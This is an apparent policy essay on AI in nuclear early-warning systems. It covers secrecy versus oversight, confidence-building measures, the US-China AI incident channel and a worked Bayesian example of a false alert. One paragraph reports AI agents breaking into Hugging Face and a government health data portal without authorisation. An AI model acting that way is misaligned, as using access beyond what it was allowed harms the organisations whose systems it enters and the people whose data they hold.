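Secrecy can stop a check from working inside the government as well as outside it. Intelligence agencies hide the identities of their agents even from most colleagues with security clearance. In the invented case, perhaps only the agency that runs the agent could have noticed that the two reports came from the same source. The agency could give each source a code so that software can recognise when reports share a source without revealing a name, though a spy could still learn something from the code.

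Outsiders see much less, and suppliers may treat training data and test results as trade secrets. Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a committee on advanced AI by April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by the end of June. The Pentagon must give Congress an unclassified notice when it waives its review rules for an autonomous weapon, but that requirement does not cover warning software.

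The Arms Control Association wants independent audits of how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations. Auditors with security clearance could carry these out without publishing secrets, as GAO did when it examined NORAD's computers in 1981, but they would still need the government's cooperation. In late November 2026, an item carried with Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that Trump had told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests. This could make it harder for a committee to get a supplier's test results without going through the administration whose system it is examining.

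Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of members of Parliament, can examine secret material from the intelligence agencies and military intelligence. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages before the committee publishes a report. The public would then have to trust the committee's conclusion without seeing the error rates behind it.

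## Transparency and crisis communication between rivals

A rival government usually knows even less about a state's warning software than that state's own parliament does. When its satellites show bombers leaving their bases, it has to guess whether the other side is planning an attack, fears one or is reacting to a software error. Governments use confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, to make wrong guesses less likely. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, distinguish these measures from arms control, which limits weapons, and suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI.

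### What a rival needs to know

To interpret an alert correctly, a rival would first need to know what the other side allows its AI to do. If the software only filters satellite tracks, its errors could explain an alert about missiles in flight but not one about troop movements. If it also estimates intentions, an alert with no obvious cause might result from a software error.

The rival would also need to know who checks the output before forces move. If two officers must agree, the bombers' departure means that at least two people found the threat believable. But the departure may mean only that a program failed if its score alone is enough to send the bombers.

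It helps rivals to know the dates of each other's tests as well as the results. If Soviet officers had known about NORAD's computer tests in November 1979, they would have had an innocent explanation for why American fighters took off. A notice about a malfunction helps most if it reaches the rival before the rival has responded.

| Rival's question | Answer that would help | Detail a state would probably withhold |
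|---|---|---|
| What may AI do? | It filters tracks and sorts reports but does not estimate the chance of an attack | Which sensors and reports it uses |
| Who checks it? | Two officers compare a second source before forces move | How long the check takes and who can skip it |
| How do engineers test it? | Independent testers approve each version; large live tests take place on these dates | Error rates and the tricks that fooled it |
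| Has it failed? | A false assessment caused tonight's alert, and the bombers will return by noon | The cause of the fault |

### Why states keep the details secret

A rival can exploit a weakness that a state discloses. If a government revealed that its warning filter often discards detections of missiles with a faint plume, its rival could try to build such missiles. Admitting a failure afterwards could also show the rival which kind of false data had fooled the system.

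Disclosing a strength can do harm too, because proof that a state's AI can find mobile launchers would alarm the rival that owns them. A country with a small arsenal has more reason for secrecy, because uncertainty about where its weapons are helps protect them. China has long justified its secrecy on these grounds.

A rival would also struggle to verify what it was told. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI offers nothing comparable to measure. Few governments would let a rival's inspector into a warning centre anyway, and engineers could replace the program once the inspector left.

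### Unilateral statements and shared terms

Messmer suggests that leaders who cannot agree on a joint text could each declare, without negotiation, that they will not use AI in nuclear launch decisions. China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is a precedent. It has remained official policy, but in 2020 the admiral commanding American nuclear forces told senators that he could "drive a truck through" it. China's practice of storing most warheads apart from missiles probably did more to make the pledge believable than the declaration itself, because foreign intelligence services could observe some of this storage. They would have no similar visible sign that a state was keeping a pledge about software.

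Exchanging doctrine and terminology could at least prevent misunderstandings about what a pledge covers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command-and-control systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for detecting threats, planning and directing forces. A joint promise to keep some kind of AI out of "NC3" might therefore cover America's warning satellites but not China's.

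In 2015, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, which China had coordinated. It showed that rivals could agree on definitions, but it did little to settle their disputes about doctrine. A glossary involves little compliance to check, whereas officers can compare a rival's stated doctrine with how its forces behave in exercises. Even so, a government may abandon its stated rules in a crisis.

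Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. States may find this easier than describing their own software, because they would not have to reveal anything about it.

### Incident notices and hotlines

In 2021 the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. They modelled it on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for encounters at sea.

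The closest precedent for handling false warnings is a 1971 US-Soviet agreement. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement was in force during the false alarm of November 1979, but it did not prevent Brezhnev's angry letter to Carter. Its wording would also fit AI badly, because a program that wrongly indicates that a rival intends to attack has not detected an object, and there may be no interference to report.

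Routine notices have a better record. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue even though it was suspending its last arms treaty with the United States. Each side can check that the other is complying because satellites would reveal an unannounced launch. A software malfunction is much easier to hide, because outsiders may not notice it unless forces move. Even an honest notice can fail to reach the right people, as Norway's did before its rocket launch in 1995.

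Governments may also be slow to admit a mistake. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but its officers had to interpret the missile's flight without an explanation.

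The Moscow-Washington hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, worked well in a comparable case during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war.

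Even a hotline that operators test every hour may go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Joint exercises on false alarms

At the end of 1999, the United States and Russia both worried that the change of date to 2000 might make computers produce false missile warnings. Russian officers therefore spent several weeks beside American ones at a temporary centre in Colorado, watching shared missile-launch data. The date change caused no false attack warning, so the two countries never tested whether the arrangement could calm a real alarm.

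In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but the project stalled over matters such as taxes and legal liability. Four American elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and former senator Sam Nunn, called for its completion in 2008, but it never opened.

A joint exercise on AI could be simpler than a shared centre. Officers from both countries could work through a simulated false alert using invented data, so neither side would have to reveal its real software. Each side could learn how long the other needs to find an error and whom it would call. Each government could easily see whether the other took part, but not whether its officers behaved as they would in a real crisis. Each side might also worry about teaching a rival how its officers make decisions.

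### Agreed limits on AI in NC3

Messmer proposes extending the November 2024 US-China statement on human control to all nuclear-armed states. Kimball has proposed stricter limits, such as banning AI from selecting nuclear targets.

The 1994 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries is a useful comparison because, like a limit on AI, it concerned settings inside computers. It was a friendly gesture, but neither side could verify it, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A limit on AI would have the same weaknesses. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

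Limits on the number of weapons ready for immediate use would be easier to check than limits on software. For example, satellite images can show whether bombers are waiting on a runway.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after three years of intermittent contact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments first held high-level talks on AI dangers in California in 2023. When American officials raised the risk of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation called the risk academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

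Interest revived in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed the US and Chinese governments. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of the new dialogue in September. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel.

The White House and China's State Council made almost identical announcements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". The State Council called it AI and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each announcement covers the channel in one sentence, which does not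 define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name the officials who would answer.

Public discussion has mostly concerned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says such unauthorised access would be a likely trigger for a notice between the US and China. He adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

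Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States need to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The overlap with Triolo's list suggests that agreement on procedures is possible.

Negotiators could easily leave a false assessment by warning software out of their definition of an incident, because it stays inside one government until that government's forces move, whereas a rogue agent that enters a foreign network has already affected the other country. The dialogue also grew out of trade talks led by economic officials. Unless the channel connects to military commanders, a notice about a false alert could take too long to reach the people watching the bombers.

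By mid-November, the channel still appeared to be in preparation. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention a rule on military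 operations. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Like the November 2024 statement, Bessent's version does not cover the assessments on which people base military decisions.

It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place, as no public confirmation has surfaced. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming.

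### Talks among the nuclear powers

The latest summit on nuclear risks included only three of the five recognised nuclear powers. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as all five powers had in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

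Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the declaration sets no deadline or format for the new talks. The leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but no published account mentions a commitment on AI in early warning. Xi called for open communication channels and ways to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

China may prefer talks about communication to talks about weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argues that three-way nuclear negotiations are neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. That objection is weaker against a rule on reporting false alarms, because the rule would not limit anyone's arsenal. Britain and France would also need to join for the rule to cover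 all five nuclear-weapon states.

### One false alert, with and without a message

A hypothetical case shows what a notification channel could change. At 02:00, Blue's software wrongly flags a Red exercise as cover for attack preparations. At 03:00, Blue's commander sends bombers to smaller airfields, and by 04:00 Red's satellites have detected them. At 04:30, Blue's analysts discover that the software had treated an old report as new, and the commander decides to recall the bombers.

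Without a channel, Red knows only that the bombers have moved. Suppose Red had put the chance that Blue was planning an attack at 1 per cent. Suppose Blue would disperse its bombers 90 per cent of the time if it were planning one, and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the dispersal raises Red's estimate to about 31 per cent. Red moves its mobile missiles out of garrison at 05:00, and Blue's officers begin to doubt that the software was wrong. Blue may then cancel the bombers' return, and the two states enter the spiral of mutual fear that deterrence theory describes.

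If Blue has a channel to Red, it sends a message at 04:40. Blue explains that a software error caused the alert, lists the aircraft that moved and promises that they will be back by 08:00. It does not name the program or explain how it failed, so Red learns little that it could exploit.

One objection is that Red would not believe the message, since a government planning an attack would also want Red to wait three more hours. If an attacker would be as likely to send the message as a government that had made a mistake, Red's estimate stays at 31 per cent. If an attacker would be half as likely to send it, the estimate falls only to about 19 per cent.

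The promise to bring the bombers back is more useful, because Red can check it. Suppose, as the worst case, that the promise alone gives Red no evidence, and that a mistaken Blue would return its bombers on time in 80 per cent of cases but an attacking Blue in only 5 per cent. Once Red sees the bombers land, its estimate of the probability that Blue is attacking falls from 31 to about 3 per cent. If they do not land on time, it rises to about 68 per cent. Blue should therefore promise only what it can deliver, with some allowance for bad weather and broken aircraft.

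This works only if Red can safely wait until 08:00. Bombers take hours to reach distant targets, so Red could hold its missiles in garrison and watch. If the alert involved missiles that could strike within half an hour, Red might have to decide before Blue could show that it was standing down.

Blue's message would be more convincing if it arrived before Red had noticed the bombers, since an attacker would be unlikely to draw attention to its own bombers. Red would also need to know that the message was genuine. Forgers have already impersonated a foreign minister on a video call, so the two governments would need a secure line and codes agreed in advance.

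Earlier notices could make this one easier to believe. If Blue had reported smaller faults in calm years, and Red had been able to confirm some of them, Red would have a record to judge the new message against. But Red would also have learned something from each notice about how Blue's warning system fails, so Blue might never have sent them.
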